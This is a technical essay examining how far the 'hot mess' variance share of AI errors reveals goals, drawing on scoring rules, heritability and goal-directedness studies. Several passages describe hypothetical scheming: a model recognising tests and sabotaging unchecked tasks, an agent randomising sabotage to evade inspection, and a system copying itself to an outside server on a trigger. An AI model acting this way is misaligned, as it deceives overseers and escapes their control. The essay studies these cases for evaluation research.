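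A better experiment would assign a length to each run at random. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) describes suitable instructions, which ask for the same question to be answered in a single line, in three steps or fewer, in about seven steps, in roughly fifteen, or with no limit. With random assignment, a long run would no longer be a sign that the model was having difficulty. The experimenter would need to keep the temperature and worked examples the same, and to phrase each instruction in several ways so that an effect of wording wasn't mistaken for an effect of length. The experimenter would also need to compare runs by assigned length, even when a model didn't follow the instruction, because the actual length wouldn't be fully random.

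If the share rose with assigned length, we would know that asking for longer reasoning makes errors less consistent on those questions. The experimenter could also test the LessWrong critic's explanation by including questions with different numbers of plausible wrong answers and checking whether the share rose more on questions that had more of them.

### From tests to ordinary use

People will use a model for a different mix of tasks than the test contained. If we know the variance and error for each kind of task, we can recalculate the share for the new mix, as we did for migrations and display bugs. This only works if the model behaves the same way on a task in ordinary use as it did in the test.

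Models can often tell evaluations from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. The probability that a model rated a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These results also depend on the sample, because about 11 per cent of the variance in the ratings came from which model had produced the real transcripts, and this could change how the 12 models ranked.

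Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions. The first paper also reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

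In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM pointed out that a deceptive model could look incoherent but friendly while being measured. For example, an agent might do 100 kinds of task and fail each one in 1 per cent of its test runs, giving it a variance share of 0.99. In ordinary use, it might realize that nobody is checking five of those tasks and sabotage them every time. If it did all 100 equally often, its share would fall to 0.16. Testers could not have foreseen this from their results, however many times they repeated the tests.

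Recognizing tests can also make a model look *less* consistent than it would be in ordinary use. If it treats half of its runs as tests and is more careful in those, the difference between the careful and careless runs counts as variance. Once it is in real use and no longer treats its runs as tests, it may be careless every time.

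## How far the share depends on the scoring rule

The same answers from a model can produce different variance shares under different scoring rules, because the rule determines how much each mistake counts and which answer serves as the average. Hägele and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions with the Brier score, cross-entropy and 0/1 error. Their main measure for these questions is the variance share under cross-entropy.

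### Three ways to split the error

Write each answer as a list of probabilities, one per option. A model that just picks a letter gives that letter a probability of 1 and the others 0. The Brier score is the squared distance between this list and the correct list, which has a 1 for the right option and 0 elsewhere. It splits in the same way as squared distance between single numbers:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\|y-m\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|m-f\|^2}_{\text{variance}},$$

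where $y$ is the correct list, $f$ is the list from one run and $m$ is the ordinary average over runs.

Cross-entropy error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a run gave to the correct option, so it is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.7 for 0.5 and about 4.6 for 0.01. It splits into two Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another, so Hägele and colleagues call this split the KL decomposition.

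The ordinary average doesn't work here. We want a central answer $g$ and a variance $V$ such that bias and variance add up to the error whichever option is correct. If $V$ changed with the answer key, it would not be a measure of the model's scatter alone. When option $c$ is correct, the average error is $-\mathbb{E}[\ln f_c]$ and the bias is $-\ln g_c$. So for every option we need

$$-\mathbb{E}[\ln f_c] = -\ln g_c + V, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \ln g_c = \mathbb{E}[\ln f_c] + V.$$

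The central answer's log-probabilities are therefore the averages of the runs' log-probabilities, all raised by the same amount. Because the probabilities in $g$ must add up to 1, that amount is

$$V = -\ln \sum_c \exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\ln f_c]\big).$$

In other words, $g$ is a geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1.

*A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025) gives a short proof of the decomposition for a family of scoring rules. Each rule comes from a convex function, and the central answer is the one at which that function's gradient equals its average gradient over runs. For squared distance, the gradient is proportional to the answer, so we average the answers. For KL, the gradient is the answer's logarithm plus a constant, so we average the logarithms.

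Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 in half its runs and 0.5 in the rest. The ordinary average is 0.7 and the KL central answer is 0.75. The Brier error is 0.26, of which 0.08 is variance, a share of 0.31. The KL error is 0.40, of which 0.11 is variance, a share of 0.28. With moderate probabilities like these, the choice of rule barely changes the share.

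The third rule, 0/1 error, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Hägele and colleagues split it into bias and variance using the method in Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*. The central answer is the one the model gives most often. The bias is 0 if that answer is right and 1 if wrong, and the variance is the fraction of runs that give any other answer.

If a model is right in 60 per cent of its runs on a question and chooses the wrong answer B in the rest, its bias is 0 and its variance is 0.4, which add up to its error of 0.4. If it is right in only 40 per cent of its runs on a second question and chooses B in the rest, its bias is 1 and its variance is still 0.4, but its error is 0.6. Here we have to subtract the variance from the bias, because the model is right whenever it departs from its usual answer.

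This is why Hägele and colleagues calculate no share for 0/1 error. Across the two questions, the biases add up to 1 and the variances to 0.8, but the total error is only 1, so bias would make up 100 per cent of the error and variance another 80 per cent. If we gave the second variance its minus sign, the two variances would cancel and the share would be 0, even though the model keeps changing its answer on both questions.

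Writing the multiplier on the variance as either 1 or −1 is too simple for questions with more than two options. If a model is right in 30 per cent of its runs, chooses the wrong answer B in 50 per cent and the wrong answer C in 20 per cent, the bias is 1, the variance is 0.5 and the error is 0.7. The multiplier has to be −0.6, because only three fifths of the runs that don't choose B are correct.

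Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, set three conditions for splitting error into bias and variance: the variance doesn't depend on the target, the bias depends on the model's answers only through the central answer, and the parts add up to the error. He proved that, apart from changes of variables, only the rules in Pfau's family can meet all three. 0/1 error isn't one of them, so it can't be split this way.

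We can still split the error rate if we let the central answer be a mixture, such as 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B, which a model that picks single letters could never give. Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, proposed a split of this kind in which the variance is never negative. For single letters, halving the Brier terms gives the same split, because a wrong letter has a Brier score of exactly 2. The resulting share is therefore the same as the Brier share.

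### The same letters under two rules

A wrong letter gives the correct option a probability of 0, which makes the KL error infinite. To avoid this, Hägele and colleagues add $10^{-12}$ to every probability and rescale. A wrong letter then has an error of $L = -\ln 10^{-12}$, or about 27.63, and a right letter has an error of almost 0.

A model that guesses uniformly among four options is wrong three quarters of the time, so its Brier error is $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$. Its average answer is 0.25 for each option. The squared bias is therefore $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$, which leaves a variance of 0.75 and a variance share of $0.75 / 1.5 = 0.50$.

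Under KL, the same guesser has an error of $0.75L = 20.72$. Its average log-probability is the same for every option, so the central answer again gives each option 0.25. The bias is $-\ln 0.25 = 1.39$, which leaves a variance of 19.34 and a variance share of 0.93.

The model that is right (A) 60 per cent of the time and otherwise always chooses B has a Brier error of $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ and a squared bias of $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$, so its variance is 0.48 and its share is 0.60. Under KL, its error is $0.4L = 11.05$. The average log-probability is $-0.4L$ for A and $-0.6L$ for B, which makes A about 250 times as likely as B in the central answer. The bias is therefore only 0.004, and the share is nearly 1.

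If we swap the frequencies so that the model is right 40 per cent of the time, B is 250 times as likely as A in the central answer. The KL bias is 5.53 out of an error of $0.6L = 16.58$, so the variance share is 0.67, compared with 0.40 under the Brier score.

| Behaviour | Brier error | Brier variance | Brier share | KL error | KL variance | KL share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses uniformly among four options | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 20.72 | 19.34 | 0.93 |
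| Right 60%, otherwise always B | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 11.05 | 11.05 | nearly 1 |
| Right 40%, otherwise always B | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 16.58 | 11.05 | 0.67 |

With so small a constant, the KL variance for letters is roughly $L$ times the fraction of runs that differ from the most common answer. The error is $L$ times the fraction of runs that are wrong, so $L$ cancels:

$$\text{KL share} \approx \frac{\text{fraction of runs that differ from the most common answer}}{\text{fraction of runs that are wrong}}.$$

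The approximation is a little high when several answers are equally common, as with the guesser. It shows that the KL share gets close to 1 once the right answer is clearly the most common one, so a model that is right 60 per cent of the time has almost the same share as one that is right 99 per cent of the time.

The two rules can also rank models in opposite orders. A model that is never right and divides its answers equally among three wrong options has a share of 0.33 under Brier and 0.63 under KL. A model that is right 35 per cent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer has a share of 0.35 under Brier and 0.54 under KL. The second model is therefore slightly more incoherent than the first under Brier but less incoherent under KL.

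The smoothing constant affects the result too, although it exists only to avoid infinite values. For the uniform guesser, a constant of $10^{-3}$ gives a KL share of 0.73, $10^{-6}$ gives 0.87 and $10^{-12}$ gives 0.93.

Under the Brier score, as with pass/fail tasks, a high share doesn't mean random answering. The guesser answers as randomly as possible, but its Brier share is only 0.50. If a model picks a wrong letter in a fraction $q$ of its runs on a four-option question, its Brier share is at most $1 - 2q/3$, which it reaches when its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong letters. The share can therefore approach 1 only when mistakes are rare.

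### Stated probabilities

The calculations above show how sensitive the share can be to the scoring rule, but they don't show that the published figures are wrong. They don't re-analyze the main GPQA results for Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which came from stated probabilities.

Stated probabilities make the rules agree better unless the model is very confident. Suppose a question has two options, and a model strongly favours one in half its runs and the other in the rest:

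| Probability given to the favoured option | Brier share | KL share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The KL bias is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, in every row because the central answer is always half and half, so only the variance grows. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) uses a case like this to prove that the ratio of bias to variance under KL can take any positive value. Most people would see little difference between a model that switches between two answers with 99 per cent certainty and one that does so with 99.9 per cent certainty, but the second has a noticeably higher KL share.

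Hägele and colleagues describe the probability format only for the frontier models, so the Qwen3 results on model size and the results on multiple-choice safety questions both appear to come from single-letter answers. KL is the main measure for both. The choice of scoring rule matters most for single-letter answers. This fits the October 2026 re-measurement, in which the effect of model size depended on the measure.

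### Whether the published results agree

The paper addresses concerns about the scoring rule by stating that all three decompositions produce qualitatively similar results. The appendices support this for the direction of the main trend. On GPQA, variance rose more steeply than bias with reasoning length under all three rules. The share also rose under both Brier and KL, but 0/1 error has no share to compare.

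They also plotted both shares for Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on GPQA, and the two differed slightly. These models sometimes gave no readable answer, in which case the researchers recorded equal probabilities for all four options. That gives a Brier score of 0.75, three eighths of the score for a wrong letter, but a KL error of 1.39, only a twentieth of the error for a wrong letter.

The two scoring rules differ more in the experiment on averaging o4-mini's answers. Hägele and colleagues reported the Brier version in the main text, where averaging left the bias unchanged. In the KL version, the bias fell slightly as the groups grew, which they attributed to smoothing. But they averaged probabilities, whereas the KL central answer comes from averaging log-probabilities, so the bias can change even without smoothing. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the KL bias of single runs is $-\ln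 0.75 = 0.29$. Averaging the probabilities over many runs gives about 0.7, with a bias of $-\ln 0.7 = 0.36$. Averaging the log-probabilities instead would leave the KL bias unchanged.

Two scoring rules can give the same trend in the variance share but different levels. The revised blog post claims that errors are "variance dominated" on long tasks, which is true only if the share is above one half. For a model that guesses uniformly, the share is exactly one half under Brier and far higher under KL. So the finding that the share rises with length is more robust than any claim about whether bias or variance is larger.

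### Unit tests and free text

For SWE-bench, Hägele and colleagues used squared distance and gave every unit test within an issue equal weight. Some tests check whether the agent fixed the bug, and others check that existing features still work. A user would usually care most about the first kind, but an issue may have many more of the second.

Suppose an issue has one test for the bug and 99 for existing features. An agent never fixes the bug, and in half its runs it also breaks 20 features. The bug test adds 1 to the error and nothing to the variance. Each of the 20 fragile tests adds 0.5 to the error and 0.25 to the variance. The share is $5/11$, or about 0.45. If we counted only complete fixes, the agent would fail every run in the same way and its share would be 0.

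The weighting also affects how much each issue counts. An agent that leaves a bug unfixed and breaks nothing has an error of 0.01 on an issue with 100 tests and 1 on an issue with a single test. The error over unit tests and the rate of complete fixes are both reasonable measures, but one can worsen while the other improves. On issues where agents took more actions, the error over unit tests generally rose, but so did o3-mini's rate of complete fixes.

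The free-text safety questions have no target, so variance can be calculated for them but a variance share cannot. To measure the variance, Hägele and colleagues removed the reasoning from each reply and used an OpenAI embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they averaged the lists from 30 replies and calculated the lists' average squared distance from that average.

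Embedding variance also mixes differences in position with differences in wording. A model might object to being disconnected in all 30 runs but phrase the objection differently each time, which would give a positive variance. Another might alternate between "I would accept this" and "I would not accept this", reversing its position in very similar words. To tell these cases apart, someone has to classify the position each reply takes. If longer reasoning leads to longer or more varied explanations, embedding variance could rise with reasoning length even when the model's position never changes.

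Researchers could create a target by writing an ideal reply and embedding it. The bias would then depend partly on how closely the model's style matched theirs.

### Liability and observed scales

Geneticists face a similar problem with diseases, because they want to study a gradual risk but can observe only whether a person is affected. They often assume that everyone has some liability to the disease, that liabilities follow a normal distribution, and that people above a threshold are affected. They can then report heritability as a share of the variance in liability (the liability scale) or as a share of the variance in the yes/no outcomes, scored 1 and 0 (the observed scale).

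If a fraction $K$ of the population is affected, the conversion is

$$h^2_{\text{observed}} = h^2_{\text{liability}} \times \frac{z^2}{K(1-K)},$$

where $z$ is the height of the standard normal curve at the threshold. Cattle researchers who use the formula in *Genetic Evaluation of Beef Sires Using a Beef‐on‐Dairy Crossbred Reference Population* credit it to Dempster and Lerner. In *Accuracy of Predicting the Genetic Risk of Disease Using a Genome-Wide Approach*, the credit for the same relation goes to Robertson and Lerner.

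For a disease that affects 1 per cent of people, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average and $z$ is 0.0267. A heritability of 80 per cent on the liability scale becomes

$$0.8 \times \frac{0.0267^2}{0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 0.06,$$

or about 6 per cent on the observed scale. If the disease affected 10 per cent of people, the figure would be 27 per cent, and if it affected half of them, 51 per cent. The contribution of genes to liability is 80 per cent in every case. The observed figure is low for a rare disease because most differences in liability are between people who are all well below the threshold, and those differences don't appear in the yes/no data.

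The formula converts only the additive part of heritability. *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling* explains that most of the genetic variance on the observed scale is non-additive, especially for rare diseases. Broad-sense heritability on that scale depends on how common the disease is, so geneticists don't normally report it.

The gap is just as large in real data. *Comparison of linear and threshold models for genetic evaluation of morphological defects* reports a heritability for depigmentation in Nellore cattle of 0.54 on the liability scale and 0.12 after conversion to the observed scale. A direct analysis of the yes/no records gave 0.11. Heritability was slightly higher for loin defects than for hump defects on the liability scale (0.37 and 0.35) but slightly lower after conversion (0.07 and 0.08), although the estimates are too uncertain to rank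 the two reliably.

Someone who knows how common a disease is, and accepts the normal distribution, can convert one heritability into the other, but no formula converts a variance share from one scoring rule to another. Suppose a model answers five multiple-choice questions, fails each in half its runs, and gives the same wrong answer each time it fails a given question. Its Brier share is 0.50 and its KL share is 0.95. If it instead fails one question in 80 per cent of its runs and each of the other four in 20 per cent, its Brier share is still 0.50, but its KL share is 0.63. We would need the model's answers to each question to convert a published share from one rule to the other.

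## Whether variation between runs is evidence about goals

Even if researchers agreed on the tasks, prompts and scoring rule, they would still have to connect outcomes to goals before they could use the variance share to predict how AI systems will fail. Hägele and colleagues equate bias with consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, and variance with randomness in behaviour and outcome, but neither holds in general. A system can repeat an error because it lacks a skill, and it can vary its behaviour because that is the best way to reach a fixed goal.

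### Randomizing on purpose

A rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock will lose every game to an opponent who notices. The safest strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability. The player then wins, draws and loses equally often on average, whatever the opponent does. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

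A commenter under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* used games like this to argue against the idea that a capable system would act the same way in every run. Random play is often optimal, so the commenter thought the paper's definition would class perfect players as highly incoherent. Exploration and creative work also call for variety, and the commenter would have little use for a writing model without it. *The Power of Noise*, an essay defending randomization, adds the examples of randomized controlled trials and allocating indivisible goods.

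One reply is that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure variance in the outcome of a task, not in the individual steps. If a coding agent fixes a bug differently in each run but always passes the tests, the variance in outcome is zero. The same is true if a judge gives full marks to ten different stories.

This removes only part of the problem, because in rock-paper-scissors the outcome is random as well as the move. If we count a win as a pass and anything else as a fail, the equilibrium player passes a third of the time and has a variance share of 0.33. The player who always chooses rock and always loses has a share of 0. The equilibrium player's share is therefore lower than the commenter implied, but still higher than the losing player's. We could avoid this by scoring the whole strategy, for example by how much the best possible opponent could expect to gain per game. The equilibrium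 player would then have no error.

The reply doesn't help with the free-text safety questions, where Hägele and colleagues measured differences between the replies themselves. And scoring stories one at a time avoids penalizing variety but doesn't reward it. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* criticizes existing benchmarks because they don't penalize mode collapse, a model's tendency to keep producing the same few outputs. A tester who wanted to reward variety would have to treat a whole batch of stories as one outcome.

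A hostile system might also have good reason to randomize. Suppose an agent wants to sabotage its operator's work without getting caught. The operator loses 1 by inspecting a run, which always catches sabotage in time, and loses 1,000 if a run it doesn't inspect is sabotaged. If the agent sabotages a fraction $s$ of its runs, the operator loses $1{,}000s$ on average by skipping an inspection, so it will inspect every run if $s$ is above 1/1,000 and none if $s$ is below. In the first case the agent would always be caught, and in the second it could get away with more sabotage. In equilibrium, the agent therefore attempts sabotage at random in one run in 1,000. If we count each attempt as a failure, the agent's variance share is 0.999, although it has the same goal in every run.

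David Johnston argued that competent systems fail consistently, except where a random choice is at least as good as any other. Evading a monitor can be one of those cases, so the exception covers some of the behaviour that safety researchers most want to detect.

### Other causes of variation

Unintended variation can also have several causes. A LessWrong post from March 2026, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, distinguishes three: an agent may lose track of something it read much earlier in the task, fail to look for information it needed, or understand the situation and still act badly because its values are wrong for that case.

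The post's author expects lost information to explain most of the inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues measured, especially in long runs. A researcher could test this by repeating a failed run with the relevant information restated just before the decision. If the agent then behaved well, its values weren't the problem. To test whether the agent had failed to investigate, the researcher could give it an explicit way to request more information before taking a risky step. The author would attribute any failures that remained after both changes to the agent's values.

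The post reports no results from these tests, and its last step leaves out the possibility that a surviving failure might come from a missing skill. The three causes also don't all necessarily produce variance. An agent that never checks whether a database is in use before deleting it will make the same mistake every time, which counts as bias. But we can learn more about causes from the proposed tests than from repeated runs, because the tests change the agent's situation and check whether the failure goes away.

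### Errors that repeat without a goal

RobertM objected to the toy optimizer, arguing that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of propensity. The same objection applies to ordinary benchmarks. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction confusing because he understood a propensity as any tendency to behave in a particular way, which a lack of ability could itself cause. He asked whether RobertM meant "intention".

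We can distinguish inability from propensity without mentioning intentions. A failure comes from inability if the system couldn't have succeeded whatever its inclinations, and from propensity if it could have succeeded but did something else. Imagine two coding agents that always leave a security check out of login pages. One can't write the check, while the other can but learned in training to prefer shorter code. Both have a variance share of 0, but if we ask each agent for the check alone, only the second can supply it. The test is less conclusive when an agent fails it, since a system could fail on purpose to hide an ability.

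Hägele and colleagues divide bias in a way that doesn't separate these two agents. Write $y$ for the outcome the designers intended, $t$ for the outcome that the training objective favours, and $m$ for the model's average outcome. Then

$$\underbrace{m-y}_{\text{bias}} = \underbrace{(m-t)}_{\text{BIAS}_{\text{MESA}}} + \underbrace{(t-y)}_{\text{BIAS}_{\text{SPEC}}}.$$

The first term is named after the "mesa-optimizer", a trained model that is itself an optimizer. The second term represents a mistake in specifying the objective.

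The two terms can partly cancel. Suppose the designers want 10, the training objective favours 14, and the model averages 11. The first term is 11 − 14 = −3 and the second is 14 − 10 = 4, so the bias and its square are both 1. As the model gets better at its training objective, its average moves towards 14 and the squared bias grows to 16. If the variance stays at 1, the variance share falls from 0.5 to 0.06. Hägele and colleagues worry about a case like this. They expect variance and the first term to approach zero as models become more capable, so the second term would dominate in badly specified settings.

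However, the first term still combines inability with the pursuit of a different goal. Write $g$ for the outcome the model would reach if it pursued its own aims without making mistakes. Then

$$m-t = \underbrace{(m-g)}_{\text{lack of ability}} + \underbrace{(g-t)}_{\text{different goal}}.$$

The game-playing agent that moved right instead of collecting the coin was good at moving right, so its errors came mainly from the second part. The small models that stalled in the toy optimizer's valley may have had only the first. We can estimate $m$ from repeated runs and get $y$ from the designers, but neither source gives us $g$, so the variance share can't show us how much of the bias comes from a wrong goal.

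### Systems that hide a goal

RobertM complained in a post that the paper basically assumed away deceptive schemers. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed because he described a schemer as failing consistently, which makes its errors bias. In a separate exchange with Johnston, RobertM wrote that schemers could look inconsistent but friendly during measurement. Johnston replied that there were reasons to expect low variance from schemers but none to expect it from systems that merely make mistakes.

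Sohl-Dickstein and RobertM seem to have different runs in mind. Sohl-Dickstein's description fits a schemer that is acting on its goal. During testing, though, a schemer that hides well does what its testers want apart from ordinary mistakes, so its results look like those of an honest model with the same abilities. A high variance share in testing is therefore about as likely with a schemer as without one, and observing it should barely change anyone's estimate of the odds that the model is a schemer.

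A less careful schemer might sometimes act during tests. Suppose a system copies itself to an outside server in one run out of 1,000 and otherwise succeeds. With pass/fail scoring, its variance share is 0.999. A system that makes one harmless slip per 1,000 runs, a different one each time, has the same share.

Recording the type of failure barely helps. If we treat each type as a separate wrong answer and use the Brier score, the variance share is 0.999 when all the failures are the same and just under 0.9995 when they are all different. The squared bias is tiny in both cases because we average the harmful act with 999 successes. Someone has to compare the failures with one another to notice that the system always does the same thing when it fails. They also need enough runs, since a set of 30 has only a 3 per cent chance of including the act.

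The same behaviour can count as bias or variance, depending on whether its trigger is fixed in the task set or appears at random. Suppose the system copies itself whenever it finds an administrator's password. If one of 1,000 tasks always contains such a password, the system fails that task in every run and passes the others, so its variance share is 0. If the password instead appears at random in one in 1,000 runs of each task, the share is 0.999, even though the system follows the same rule.

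| Behaviour over 1,000 tasks | Total error | Total variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful act at random in one run in 1,000 of every task | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Harmful act in every run of one task | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful act in every run of one task, ordinary mistakes in 1% of runs of the others | 10.99 | 9.89 | 0.90 |
| No trigger in the tests, ordinary mistakes in 1% of runs of every task | 10 | 9.9 | 0.99 |

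In the third row, the testers included the trigger and the system acted on it every time, but ordinary mistakes still raise the share to 0.90. Sohl-Dickstein's claim that a schemer's failures are mostly bias therefore holds only if the tests contain the trigger, the system reliably acts on it, and the system makes few other mistakes.

### Direct tests of goal pursuit

Researchers have more direct ways to study whether a system pursues a goal. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) lists goal-directed behaviour separately from temporal coherence, or consistency across memory, context and intent. An agent could have one without much of the other.

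Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate what a model can do from what it bothers to do. They define goal-directedness as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0},$$

where $R$ is the model's average score on a task, $R_0$ is the score from acting at random, and $R_c$ is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A value of 1 means full use, and 0 means that the model did no better than chance.

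In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower using two blocks from a set of three to five. Each block was 5 to 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure the blocks as often as it liked. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, the standard deviation is 0.8 centimetres for a single measurement and about 0.25 centimetres for the average of ten.

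To estimate $R_c$, Everitt and colleagues had each model do only the measuring task and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that misjudged heights by the same amounts and always picked the two blocks it judged tallest.

Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, and two models both build towers that average 16. If the first model measures well enough that it could average 17, its goal-directedness is $(16-15)/(17-15)$, or 0.5. If the second measures so poorly that it could average at most 16, its goal-directedness is 1. The two models could produce identical outcomes, and so have identical variance shares, even though only the first could have built taller towers.

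Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the spring of 2025, with 30 random seeds for each task and number of blocks. Most models failed to use their abilities fully, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Models often measured the blocks too few times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

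These models are several generations old. The score depends on breaking the task into the right abilities, and it measures only how hard a model works towards an assigned goal, so a scheming model that did its assigned job diligently would score 1.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. The model, OpenAI's freely downloadable GPT-OSS-20B, had to find its way to a goal square on 300 grids, ten times on each. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, with varying numbers of walls. On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest.

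In another experiment, the researchers put a useless key on the grid. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. Some non-optimal moves would be towards the key by chance, so the 75 per cent figure somewhat overstates the key's effect.

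If all these runs had used one grid and we had scored only whether the model reached the goal, the variance share would have been 0.989. We might have concluded that its few failures were random, but its individual moves suggest a consistent attraction to something irrelevant to the task. Scoring outcomes instead of moves makes sense for rock-paper-scissors, but here it would leave out the most informative evidence.

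Arghal and colleagues also asked whether wrong moves came from a wrong picture of the grid. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to work out what was in each square from the larger model's internal activity. Its maps were right for about 70 per cent of squares. The probe usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions but was less accurate about walls.

On average across grid sizes, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been optimal on the decoded map. Many errors may therefore have come from an agent competently pursuing the right goal with an inaccurate map. A variance share can't distinguish these errors from aimless wandering.

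The 58 per cent is not conclusive, because a wrong move can match an inaccurate map by luck. The researchers also haven't shown that the model uses the information the probe found. In preliminary experiments, altering the model's internal activity at a single layer didn't change its choices.

Other researchers study goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal during a long task. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured it over more than 100,000 tokens in a simulated stock-trading job. All the agents tended to drift more in long tasks that required them to adapt and pressured them to change goals. The researchers also found evidence that agents become more likely to copy earlier patterns as their history gets longer.

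In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models. The operator's standing instructions told the agent to maximize profit, while messages during the run pushed it to reduce emissions instead. When an agent has invested its whole budget, its drift is the fraction held in stocks that serve the other goal, so an agent with 80 per cent in profitable stocks and 20 per cent in green ones has a drift of 0.2. Over 30 steps, with ten runs per model, only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted noticeably.

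The newer models did worse when they took over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed the original goal. A variance share from the first experiment would not have revealed this, because the newer models made almost no errors there.

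Some of this apparent drift was probably misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly only when the instructions made clear that the budget included stocks the agent already held. In another version of the experiment, several models recognized the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required it and the models had recovered fully in other settings.

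In another test, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its instructions to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while a version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned before acting usually switched. The agents nearly always followed one goal or the other completely.

This lends some support to Sohl-Dickstein's premise that variation in outcomes can reflect variation in goals. If an agent switched goals in half its runs and kept the old goal in the rest, its outcomes would vary because it was pursuing different goals. But we would know this only by checking which goal its investments served in each run. A pass/fail score would give the same variance share to an agent that switched goals every time but failed at the trading in half its runs.

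Researchers can also test whether a model's preferences are consistent by asking it to choose between many pairs of options and checking whether one scale of values fits all its choices. The answers can vary between runs and still fit. A standard way to model such choices gives each option a strength and sets the odds of choosing one option over another to the ratio of their strengths. Suppose a model chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and B over C two thirds of the time. The odds are two to one in each case, so a single scale predicts odds of four to one for A over C, or 80 per cent. If the model chooses A over C 80 per cent of the time, a stable set of priorities fits all its choices, even though its answer to each question varies. By contrast, no scale could fit the choices of a model that always chose tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea.

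## Which absolute quantities to report instead

In evolutionary biology, clinical medicine and medical statistics, readers have mistaken a share of variance for an amount. Researchers in each field proposed reporting an absolute quantity beside the share or in place of it. The biologists' case is the most instructive because they checked how often the two disagree.

### Evolvability and heritability

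Biologists long used heritability to compare how readily different traits can evolve. In 1992 David Houle proposed dividing the additive genetic variance $V_A$ by the square of the trait's average $m$, instead of by the total variance $V_P$:

$$\text{evolvability} = \frac{V_A}{m^2}.$$

This is the proportion by which a trait's average should change in one generation if a 1 per cent increase in the trait raises reproductive success by 1 per cent.

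Suppose two traits both average 10. The first has an additive variance of 1 and a total variance of 2, so its heritability is 0.5 and its evolvability is 1 per cent. The second has an additive variance of 4 and a total variance of 40, so its heritability is only 0.1, but its evolvability is 4 per cent. Under equally strong selection, the trait with the lower heritability evolves four times as fast.

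Real traits show the same mismatch. In *Heritability is not Evolvability*, Hansen, Pélabon and Houle (2011) collected 1,465 pairs of estimates from 157 studies and found that heritability explained 1.3 per cent of the variation in evolvability. In Houle's original data, the correlation between the two was −0.03. For simple measurements of length, heritability explained only 0.1 per cent of the variation, which suggests that mixing unlike traits had not hidden a relationship. In one careful study of monkey skulls, heritability explained 38 per cent, which is still too low for good predictions.

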